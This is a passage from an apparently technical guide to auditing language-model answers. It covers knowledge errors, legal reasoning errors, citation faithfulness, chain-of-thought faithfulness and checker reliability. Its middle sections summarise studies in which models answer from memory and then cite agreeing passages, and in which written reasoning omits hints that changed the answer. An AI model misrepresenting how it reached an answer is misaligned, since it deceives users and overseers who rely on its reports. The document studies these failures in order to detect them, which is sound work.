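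That is still high, but the four points come from only two starting models, and the base model beat the other throughout, so almost any measure that favoured it would correlate strongly with accuracy. On PubMedQA, one of the five benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy from 71.2% to 78.4% while its KI fell from 59.7% to 55.0%. The averages for information gain are even harder to interpret, because about four fifths of each one comes from a single benchmark, MedMCQA.

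*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, 2025) gives better evidence that knowledge limits some subjects more than others. Yang and colleagues compared the answers of 15 models with and without written-out reasoning. On average, reasoning raised scores by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics but only 0.5 in biology and medicine, and lowered them by 0.9 in law. They explain that reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't have and may introduce new mistakes. The models are old, though, and QwQ 32B, which was trained for long reasoning, gained 10.5 points in law. Asking a current model to think again may therefore help more than the averages suggest, but it doesn't replace looking up the rule.

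### Wrong answers with mostly correct knowledge

A wrong answer can contain a lot of correct knowledge. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025) had four language models list the facts needed for each question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Merging similar facts left about eight per question, which they call principal knowledge. An evaluator model then marked whether another model's reasoning used each fact correctly, used it incorrectly or did not use it.

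- Knowledge precision is the number of facts used correctly divided by the number used at all.
- Knowledge recall is the number used correctly divided by the number on the list.

For the six ordinary models with up to 10 billion parameters, precision was 98% to 99% in the reasoning behind correct answers and still 81% to 85% in the reasoning behind wrong ones. Two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had lower precision in the reasoning behind wrong answers, at 75.2% and 60.9%.

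A model can use most of the relevant facts correctly and still give a wrong answer. Llama 3 8B had a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 76.0% on the facts behind its wrong answers. On a list of eight facts, that averages roughly six used correctly, one or two used incorrectly and half a fact left out. One error is enough to make the answer wrong if the answer depends on it, so an auditor should start with the rule that decides the clause. Precision may also be overstated because the evaluator learned to label only the listed facts, so a false statement about something else would probably not lower it.

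Llama 3.1 8B answered one question wrongly despite using all seven listed facts correctly. The question was what a nuclear fission reactor does, and the facts included that a reactor heats water to make steam and doesn't generate electricity directly. The model still chose "generates electricity directly". A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output used only three of the facts but correctly chose "heats water".

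Hwang and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B a second attempt at questions it had missed. Where it had used some facts incorrectly, supplying those facts and the ones it had left out raised accuracy to 66.2%. About a third of the answers were still wrong with the relevant facts in the prompt. This result may also overstate what knowledge alone can fix, because some lists of facts come close to giving the answer. The list for the reactor question, for example, explicitly rules out the wrong option.

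### Problems with the same structure in two sciences

If a model fails a chemistry problem, it may lack the formula or may have applied it incorrectly. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, July 2026) is a benchmark that pairs problems from different sciences to try to separate these causes. The two problems in a pair should need the same sequence of steps but no knowledge in common. A model that solves only one of them should be missing knowledge needed for the other, since solving the first shows that it can carry out the steps.

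In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of a gas using *PV* = *nRT*, and the chemistry problem is to find the pH of a weak acid using pH = −log √(*K*ₐ*C*). Both require the model to recall a formula, substitute the values and compute the result. The match is only approximate, because only the chemistry formula involves a square root and a logarithm. A model could recall that formula correctly and still fail the problem through bad arithmetic.

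Abdaljalil and colleagues used 144 pairs of problems to study what reasoning modes improve. They made five comparisons between a reasoning model, or a model with reasoning switched on, and a standard counterpart. Across the five comparisons, 69 pairs had at least one problem that only the reasoning version solved, and 63 of those pairs (91.3%) had exactly one. They conclude that reasoning mostly helps models retrieve knowledge, since a better procedure should have helped with both problems.

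The 91.3% is weak evidence for that conclusion, because gains were rare. If gains had been spread randomly across problems, only about 2 of the 69 pairs would have had a gain on both. In fact 6 pairs did, which, if anything, suggests that some gains carried over from one science to the other. Many gains may also be noise. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9.

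The idea behind the pairs is still useful for a single answer. An auditor can ask the model the question twice, including the rule the second time, as Hwang and colleagues did for Llama's second attempts. If the answer changes from wrong to right, missing knowledge probably caused the error. If it stays wrong, the auditor should check how the model applied the rule.

### Legal errors behind correct answers

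Zhou and colleagues follow the usual order of legal analysis and divide errors about the law into four groups: source, rule, procedure and application.

| Group | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Source | Citing Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles |
| Rule | Adding a requirement of fault to apparent agency |
| Procedure | Giving 10 days for a civil appeal when the law allows 15 |
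| Application | Treating someone who knew the truth as acting in good faith |

The first, second and fourth groups roughly match the auditor's steps of searching for an authority, checking the wording and checking whether the rule applies. Procedure has its own group because lawyers rely on so many rules about courts, deadlines and appeals. The boundaries aren't perfect, since one type of source error covers both a real article that doesn't apply and a real article that the model describes inaccurately. An auditor would want to separate these, because correcting the first requires a different article and correcting the second requires an accurate description.

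The benchmark has 3,414 questions, each with a checklist of what a sound answer must get right. An LLM judge read the full record of each attempt by 18 combinations of a model, such as GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and an agent program. The judge found at least one error about the law in 87.5% to 94.4% of attempts, depending on the combination.

On questions with a fixed answer, an average of 68% of the correct responses still had at least one error about the law in their reasoning, and the rate was at least 61% for every combination of model and agent program. The rate of errors in the agent's own process, such as misreading a search result, varied much more, from 7% to 85%. So the choice of model and agent program affected how often an agent made process errors much more than how often it got the law wrong.

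These rates are too high to apply to ordinary legal questions. Zhou and colleagues kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had all failed it in four attempts each. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with legal experts on 86.9% of sampled decisions. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of sound items, a flawless answer with 15 items would have a 54% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁵), so the true share of correct answers with faulty law could be well below 68%. All the questions also concern Chinese law, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning from precedent in common-law countries.

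### Rules that differ, change or exist only in practice

Authorities sometimes disagree. A patient with a blood pressure of 135/85 has hypertension under the main American guideline, which sets the threshold at 130/80, but not under the European one, which sets it at 140/90. An auditor can't pass or fail a clause that says only "the patient has hypertension" until it names the guideline. In law, courts and scholars may hold competing views. An auditor who can't settle such a dispute can still check that the answer takes one position throughout. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an answer that describes the same contract first as not yet formed and later as void. Where no authority exists, the auditor must choose a rule and record it, as the NumTrace researchers did for most of their accounting rules.

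An answer may also rely on a rule that has changed. Another error in *LexAgentHallu* gives China's general time limit for bringing a civil claim as two years instead of three. Two years was the law until October 2017, so the model may be recalling a real rule correctly but applying it to the wrong date. The auditor therefore needs to know when the events took place as well as what the law is now.

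Accounting changes can be harder to notice because the numbers from before and after the change are both correct. Large US companies began to include most long leases in their liabilities in fiscal years starting after 15 December 2018, and many didn't restate earlier years. A company's ratio of total liabilities to equity could therefore rise in 2019 without any new borrowing. Reference material also goes out of date. The Knowledge Index compares answers with textbooks from a dataset published in 2020, so it could mark an answer wrong for correctly stating a newer guideline.

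Some professional knowledge can't simply be looked up. Chinese criminal law refers to "relatively serious circumstances", and lawyers learn the threshold for these largely from decided cases. For questions that depend on such terms, the checklists in *LexAgentHallu* give a reasonable range instead of a single correct value. An auditor without a checklist could look for similar cases or ask two specialists separately. If the specialists disagree, the clause is a matter of judgement, and the answer shouldn't present it as fact.

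### When the checker makes the same mistake

A language model that checks a rule from memory may have learned the same error as the model that wrote the answer. Checking against a retrieved text reduces this risk, but the methods above still depend heavily on models. For the Knowledge Index, GPT-4o extracts the fact, finds the reference and gives the verdict. For principal knowledge, language models wrote the reference facts, and the evaluator was trained to reproduce GPT-4o's labels.

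One of the published examples of principal knowledge contains an error. The question asks how fast the water level falls as water drips from an upside-down cone. The listed facts give the rate of change of volume with height as (π/3)*r*², which would be right if the radius of the water's surface stayed the same. Because the radius shrinks as the level falls, the correct rate is π*r*². The exam's correct answer is −16/(3π) cm per minute, but the listed rate leads to −16/π, which is three times as fast. An evaluator that relied on the list could mark a correct derivation as a mistake.

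Hwang and colleagues checked their facts, but in a way that could easily miss errors that the models share. GPT-4o, with web search, accepted 94.1% of about 4,000 facts. People then reviewed 100 of the 232 it had rejected and found that only 33 were false. Hwang and colleagues don't report reviewing any of the accepted facts, which is where shared errors would be.

*ISOSCI* also has a wrong answer among its published examples. One problem is to find the probability that the mean of 36 samples of a salt solution lies between 0.836 and 0.859, given an average concentration of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.042. The answer is about 0.878, but the printed answer is 0.6247, the correct answer to the other problem in the pair. Three language models, including the one that wrote the new problems, had screened the pairs. They were prompted to say whether the answer seemed correct, but the rule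 for accepting a pair didn't use their response, so they may have flagged the error without affecting whether the pair was accepted.

An auditor who relies on a model to check rules should give it the text of the authority and have a specialist review a sample of the rules it accepts, as well as those it rejects.

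## Checking whether the evidence and steps shown produced the answer

A model may have calculated Company A's debt-to-equity ratio of 1.0 from the company's balance sheet, or it may have learned the number from a finance website in its training data and then added a citation and a calculation that agree with it. The two answers would be identical, and every check described so far would give them the same result.

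### Two uses of an attribution

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports a statement, and the same source would support it whichever model wrote it. A contributive attribution points to a source that influenced what the model wrote.

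Their definition of the second kind covers only training documents, and depends on what a model trained without the document would have written. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would have said only "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if that model would have said "3,475,000 metres", which means the same. Later researchers also apply the distinction to the passages a system retrieves.

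*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation faithful if the model was given the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. An answer fails the last condition if the model produces it from what it learned in training and then attaches a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from its training and cite a retrieved page that says so. The output would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the page.

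### Changing the passage and asking again

One way to find out is to change the passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this procedure:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages, and find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
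4. If the false number comes back, the answer came from the passages. If the original comes back, it came from memory. If the answer has neither number, the test gives no verdict.

When the researchers changed the first iPhone's release date in the passages to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on 29 June 1967, so it had used the passages. When they changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages as support.

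The table shows the share of citable claims that came from memory, by how far the researchers moved the date. They tested all six models at the middle distance and two models at the other distances.

| Model | 2–5 years | 18–40 years | 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | | 1.2% | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | | 6.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | | 8.3% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
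| Llama-3.1-8B | | 15.7% | |

Rejecting an absurd date is sensible, so the right-hand column partly measures good judgement. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures "resistance to contradicting evidence" rather than the origin of an answer. The smallest change comes closest to testing what an auditor wants to know, and it roughly halves the rate for Qwen2.5-7B.

Other details of the test matter nearly as much. In the first version, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could describe the games of 2029. A model that took the year from the title then seemed to be answering from memory. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four.

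The test also seems to miss some use of memory. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the planted number but also gave the true one and warned that the source looked wrong. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages. That is defensible, but leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

All six models are small by current standards. The rate rises with size among the Qwen models, though the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Nobody has run this test on a frontier model, partly because the researchers' other measurements need probabilities that closed models don't provide. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports tests of five models, including a version of Gemini, on passages that contradicted the models' own knowledge. The models followed the passage less often when the fact was better known. A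 Llama model followed it 84.6% of the time for the facts it was least certain of and 53.8% for those it was most certain of. If this carries over to financial questions, a model is more likely to answer from memory about Apple than about a small water utility.

### Why checking support doesn't reveal it

In each of the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for other claims. Abbas and colleagues gave the claims and passages to an entailment model. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart was between 0.45 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, and three other entailment models did little better. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

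That argument is right about ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain this result, because the entailment model was given the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had a cited passage that still contained the claimed number. These citations were therefore wrong as well as unfaithful, and a good support check should have rejected them. Even a text search for the number would have worked, since 96.5% of the cited claims in the other group had their number in the cited passage. The experiment mainly shows that these entailment models fail to detect a changed number.

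The broader conclusion holds without the experiment. If nobody has edited the passage, a checker that sees only the passage and the clause can't tell whether the model used the passage to write the clause, because both texts would be the same either way.

The researchers had more success measuring how the model's probabilities for the number changed when they removed the passages. The best version of this method had an average AUROC of 0.79, but more than half of the claims it flagged would still have been false alarms. It mostly detects whether the model could have answered from memory, which doesn't mean that it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

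### How a model chooses what to cite

A second kind of test keeps the facts the same and tries to change which passage the model cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* ran such a test on Command R+, which its developer had trained to give citations. The test added a short phrase from an answer to a passage that didn't support the answer, then ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else.

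Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that the original lacked by measuring how often the model cited the passage with nothing planted in it. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

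Planting a phrase in a relevant but uncited passage moved the citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. The control, which leaves out the planted words, doesn't change these figures because the model then repeats its first answer. It matters a great deal for passages the answer already cited. After the planting, 79% to 90% of these were still cited, but all of them had been cited before it. Counting only citations for the relevant claim lowers the rate to between 11% and 20%. The original 55% may therefore be too high, if it counted citations anywhere in the answer. The drop from 57% to 14% must have other causes, such as the different model and scoring rule.

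Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse. The test would probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan point out a more innocent explanation for these results. The model is prompted to answer from the passages, and the doctored passage does contain some of the answer's words. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The model may have found Ledger's name in the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words.

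van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for that kind of matching inside Llama-3.1-8B. They asked for the capital of Uganda twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to add a citation. The state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The state at the answer itself mattered less. This suggests that the model cites a document largely because it mentions the same entity as the question, in a process that may run alongside answering. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, though, so the two processes may overlap, and they studied one small model with one document at a time.

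Citations can still be a fair guide to what a model used. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to name the sources for its answers. They then hid those sources and measured how much more this lowered the probability of each sentence than hiding random sources did. They also removed each source in turn to find the ones that mattered most. For passages and images from documents, hiding the cited sources had 86% of the effect of hiding the ones that mattered most. For audio clips, it had only 27%. The model named its sources in a separate step after answering, so even a citation added afterwards can point to something that influenced the answer.

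### Whether written reasoning shows how the model got there

The same doubt applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states that the prompt should affect the answer only through this written reasoning.

Two studies from 2023 showed that the reasoning a model writes often doesn't produce its answer. Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers changed, but the written reasoning didn't mention the cues. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that how often the answer changed depended heavily on the task. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7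 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models. The share of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. The exact numbers depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

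An auditor may see even less, because many products show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its final answer. Only about a third of the final answers mentioned it. Mentions were counted by keyword, so some of those in the reasoning may not be admissions that the hint had any influence.

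Hints are an artificial test, but Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning without them in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal state partway through the reasoning. They also had another language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On questions that mostly require recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On hard science questions, the classifier and the text reader improved together for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the written steps helped produce the answer. This difference between question types was smaller for the other main model, GPT-OSS 120B.

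*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers a plausible reason for this pattern: a model that is already confident gains little from working the answer out again, and if it makes a mistake on the way, it may do better to ignore the mistake and give its original answer. An auditor can look for errors in the derivation that should have changed the result. If the result is correct anyway, the steps probably didn't produce it.

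In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested for something similar by inserting flawed reasoning into the output of 12 open models. They judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful, with the most failures in mathematics and code. Their demanding standard requires, among other things, that the inserted reasoning change either the model's later reasoning or its answer, so a model can fail by sticking to a correct answer. A user might prefer that outcome, even though it shows the answer didn't depend on the steps.

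Deletion tests also suggest that many reasoning steps have little effect on the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study of multiple-choice medical questions by Afolabi and colleagues, in which deleting a single step changed the model's prediction for only about 10% of steps. But if two steps contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, so the study probably understates how much the reasoning as a whole mattered.

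The best evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, then changing the age should change the diagnosis. Five other models predicted the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without their explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

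(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about how it decides.

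Explanations can also mislead. For 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning shown produced it. Han and colleagues found only a weak link between accuracy and faithfulness after allowing for the model and task, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), some automatic measures of faithfulness were moderately informative when the model's answer was correct, but none did detectably better than chance when it was wrong, which is when an auditor needs them most. According to *Transparency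 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

### A calculation written after the answer

Suppose the model already had A's ratio of 1.0 from its training data before it generated (800 + 200) / 1,000. The calculation is a poor account of where the number came from, but anyone can still use it to check that 1.0 follows from the cited figures if debt means borrowings. Similarly, a mathematical proof is no less valid because its author guessed the theorem first.

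The auditor loses any assurance that the model chose the formula to suit the question. A balance sheet with 20 lines offers 380 ratios between two lines, and many more if lines can be added together first, so a model that starts from a memorized number has a good chance of finding some formula that gives it. This could even explain the faulty comparison between A and B. If the model had memorized 1.0 from a website that counts borrowings as debt and 1.5 from one that counts all liabilities, it would need a different definition of debt to reach each number. The safest response is to work out the formula from the question before looking at the model's version, as VeriFin does.

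A system can avoid part of the problem by having the model write a program and using the program's output as the answer. Young describes Faithful CoT, an early method of this kind by Lyu and colleagues. The program does produce the answer, but the model may still have taken the inputs from memory or chosen the formula for reasons it doesn't give. The method also works only for questions that can be turned into a program, which rules out many clinical and legal judgements.

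### When an auditor needs to know

If the auditor can completely confirm a single clause, it is enough that the evidence supports it. For example, if the current income statement lists revenue as 100, it doesn't matter whether the model read the statement or remembered the figure. How the model produced the answer matters when the auditor has to rely on something beyond the clause they are checking.

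Whether the evidence shown produced the answer matters whenever someone checks a sample of answers and accepts the rest. A model that answers from memory can pass a check on this year's filings and then keep giving the old figures after a company restates its accounts. It also matters when the answer has to come from a particular document, such as a loan agreement with its own definition of debt.

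*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that when sources conflict, models tend to rely on the passage that agrees with what they learned in training. The cited passage may then fully support the clause even though the answer omits a newer passage that contradicts it, so the auditor should search the other retrieved passages for disagreement.

Faithfulness matters most for judgements that nobody can confirm from a source. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a medical recommendation whose written reasoning leaves out a spurious correlation that the model relied on. Every stated reason could be true and well supported, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the correlation, but changing details about the patient and asking again might.

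An auditor who can rerun the system can apply the substitution test to the answer about A. Suppose the auditor raises long-term borrowings from 800 to 900, and raises total liabilities and total assets by 100 each to keep the balance sheet balanced. The ratio should then change from 1.0 to 1.1. If the model still answers 1.0, it probably isn't using the balance sheet. The change should be small enough to be believable, and it has to be made everywhere the old figures appear, including titles and any ratio already printed in the documents. One test is weak evidence about the system as a whole. Even if the model follows the edited figures in all of 30 separate tests, it could still be answering from memory nearly 10% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

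## Combining the checks into a verdict that a reader can use

The checks give each clause up to four results, covering its evidence, what its numbers refer to, its reasoning and the knowledge it relies on. A reader usually wants to know only whether to rely on the answer. An auditor can combine the results into one score or show them separately, and this choice affects which faults the reader learns about.

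### An average, a strict rule or separate results

Suppose 95% of the clauses in a set of answers pass the evidence check, 90% pass the reasoning check and 85% pass the knowledge check. The average, 90%, makes models easy to compare, but it isn't the share of clauses that are right. A clause with a perfect citation and the wrong formula is wrong, yet its citation still raises the average.

A stricter rule accepts a clause only if it passes every check it needs. The three pass rates don't determine how many clauses that is, so someone has to count them. If 5 out of 100 clauses fail on evidence, 10 on reasoning and 15 on knowledge, the share that passes can range from 70%, when no clause fails more than one check, to 85%, when every clause that fails on evidence or reasoning also fails on knowledge. If failures are independent, the share is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 72.7%.

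A whole answer is less likely to be free of faults than a single clause. With 72.7% of clauses free of faults, about 20% of five-clause answers would be too if the clauses failed independently (0.727⁵). The true share is probably higher, because one misread table can cause faults in several clauses of the same answer.

The strict rule also gives the same verdict to an invented source and a missing detail. A reader who saw only Claude Opus 5's 37.1% rate of full support in the clinical study might think the model had invented most of its sources, although its quotations were genuine.

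Reporting the result of each check separately avoids this, provided the possible results include "not needed" and "not checked". A revenue figure copied from an income statement needs no calculation, so it shouldn't lose marks for lacking one. A ratio shouldn't pass if nobody has checked its definition. It seems best to use the strict rule to decide whether to accept a clause, and to show the separate results so that the reader knows why.

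### What a checker's mistakes do to the verdict

The check results so far have all been correct, but real checkers can't guarantee that. Suppose 900 of 1,000 clauses are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It passes 875 clauses, 855 right and 20 wrong, so 97.7% of the clauses it passes are right. It flags the other 125, but 45 of those (36%) are also right.

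A flag is therefore a reason to look at a clause. A system that automatically rewrote every flagged clause would risk spoiling 45 good ones to fix 80 bad ones.

A person who reviews all 125 flags without error will find 80 of the 100 wrong clauses. The other 20 are among the clauses that passed, and a reviewer would have to read about 44 of those to find each one. A random sample of 100 passed clauses has about a 10% chance of containing none of the 20. An auditor should still take such samples, because reviewing only the flags can't show how much the checker misses.

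The same checker gives very different results on better or worse answers.

| Right clauses per 1,000 | Passed | Share of passed that are right | Flagged | Share of flagged that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 650 | 87.7% | 350 | 8.6% |
| 900 | 875 | 97.7% | 125 | 36.0% |
| 980 | 935 | 99.6% | 65 | 75.4% |

As models improve, a larger share of a checker's flags are false alarms, as happened when VeriFin checked GPT-5.5. Reviewers who have dismissed many false alarms may start dismissing correct flags too, so a checker that worked well with an older model may need a stricter threshold for raising a flag with a newer one.

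The pass rate also differs from the share of clauses that are right, which in the first example is 90%, not 87.5%. An auditor can correct for this after using a hand-labelled sample to measure how often the checker passes right clauses (here 95%) and wrong ones (20%): (0.875 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.90. The correction works only if the sample resembles the answers being checked. A faulty checker can be off by much more, as NumTrace's first scoring program was.

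### Deciding what to review first, and how to repair it

When there are too many flags to review, the auditor has to put them in order. Gu and colleagues give each claim in EVIDENCELENS a review priority, which is the sum of four parts:

- half the amount by which the model's confidence exceeds the support for the claim, if it does
- 0.3 if any source contradicts the claim
- 0.1 if all the evidence is of one type (text, tables or charts)
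- 0.1 if the claim is an explanation and its support is below 0.65

An explanation with a confidence of 0.9 and a support score of 0.5 has a priority of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6 if a footnote contradicts it and its evidence is in both text and tables. A revenue figure from one table, with a confidence of 0.95 and a support score of 0.9, has a priority of 0.025 + 0.1 = 0.125.

That order is sensible, but the formula would give little weight to the comparison between companies A and B. No source contradicts the comparison and it isn't an explanation, so with a confidence of 0.9 and support of 0.8 it would score 0.15, barely more than the revenue figure. An auditor could add a term for clauses that would change under another definition, and another for the clause that answers the user's question.

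The kind of failure determines the repair and who is able to make it.

| What failed | Repair | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Find a real source or delete the clause | Any careful reader |
| The passage lacks a detail | Search the same documents for a passage that gives it | A program, then a reader |
| The clause is stronger than its source | Weaken the clause | Any careful reader |
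| The number belongs to another company, period or unit | Fetch the right number and redo every calculation that uses it | Someone who knows the documents |
| The calculation gives a different result | Correct the result and every clause that depends on it | A program |
| The rule is wrong or out of date | Replace it with the current rule and apply that | A specialist |
| The rule is right but doesn't fit the case | Choose one that fits and use it throughout | A specialist |

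Some clauses should be qualified rather than accepted or rejected. In one case that Gu and colleagues describe, a company has cut its forecast, and an analyst is trying to tell whether demand is weak or distributors are only running down their stock. A chart shows a short dip in shipments but doesn't establish that demand has collapsed, so the analyst should keep the claim and qualify it.

### The completed audit

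The table applies all of this to the answer about companies A and B.

| Clause | Evidence | What the numbers refer to | Reasoning | Knowledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A has borrowings of 800 and 200, and equity of 1,000 | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Not needed | Accept |
| 2. A's debt-to-equity ratio is 1.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, if debt means borrowings | Accept, with the definition stated |
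| 3. B has liabilities of 1,500 and equity of 1,000 | Pass | Pass | Not needed | Not needed | Accept |
| 4. B's debt-to-equity ratio is 1.5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, if debt means all liabilities | Accept, with the definition stated |
| 5. B has more debt relative to equity than A | Pass, from clauses 2 and 4 | Fail: the ratios measure different things | Pass: 1.5 > 1.0 | Fail: the definitions differ | Reject |

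The four pass rates are 100%, 80%, 100% and 67%, which average 87%, even though the comparison the user asked for fails. In the last row, one fault caused two checks to fail, which shows why failures are rarely independent.

The auditor has to choose one definition to repair the comparison. The balance sheets give total liabilities for both companies, so the corrected answer could read: "If debt includes all liabilities, Company A has more debt relative to equity, at 1.9 against 1.5. If debt includes only borrowings, A's ratio is 1.0, but B's balance sheet doesn't show its borrowings separately." This version uses A's total liabilities of 1,900, which the first answer didn't cite, so it needs a new citation and another evidence check. The audit should also record that nobody has tested whether the model used the balance sheets.

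### Whether readers check what they can check

An audit report helps only if people use it, and experiments with ordinary citations give some reason to doubt that they will. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to pages from other participants' questions.

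Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. According to the paper's summary, even irrelevant citations raised trust, but the detailed results are less clear. People trusted irrelevant citations less than relevant ones. Their average trust was 7.55 when they had looked at an irrelevant citation and 7.73 when the answer had no citations, a difference that wasn't significant. But they looked at the citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and "looking" meant moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. The analysis also seems to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which would make the effects look more certain than they are.

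Trust is an attitude, but *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured a behavior, whether people followed wrong answers. The study gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The sources were real and mostly accurate. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

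| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, and adding an explanation removed most of that benefit. Explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. (Agreement with wrong answers is high throughout because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

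Which display is better depends on how often the model is right. Compared with showing sources alone, showing both raises people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the model is right and lowers it by 8.7 points when it is wrong. If readers behaved the same way with a better model, showing both would be better once the model was right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, people would be about 74% accurate with both and 69% accurate with sources alone. They would be 90% accurate if they accepted every answer, so a display can raise overall accuracy by stopping people from checking.

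Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they didn't, though those who opened sources may already have been more careful.

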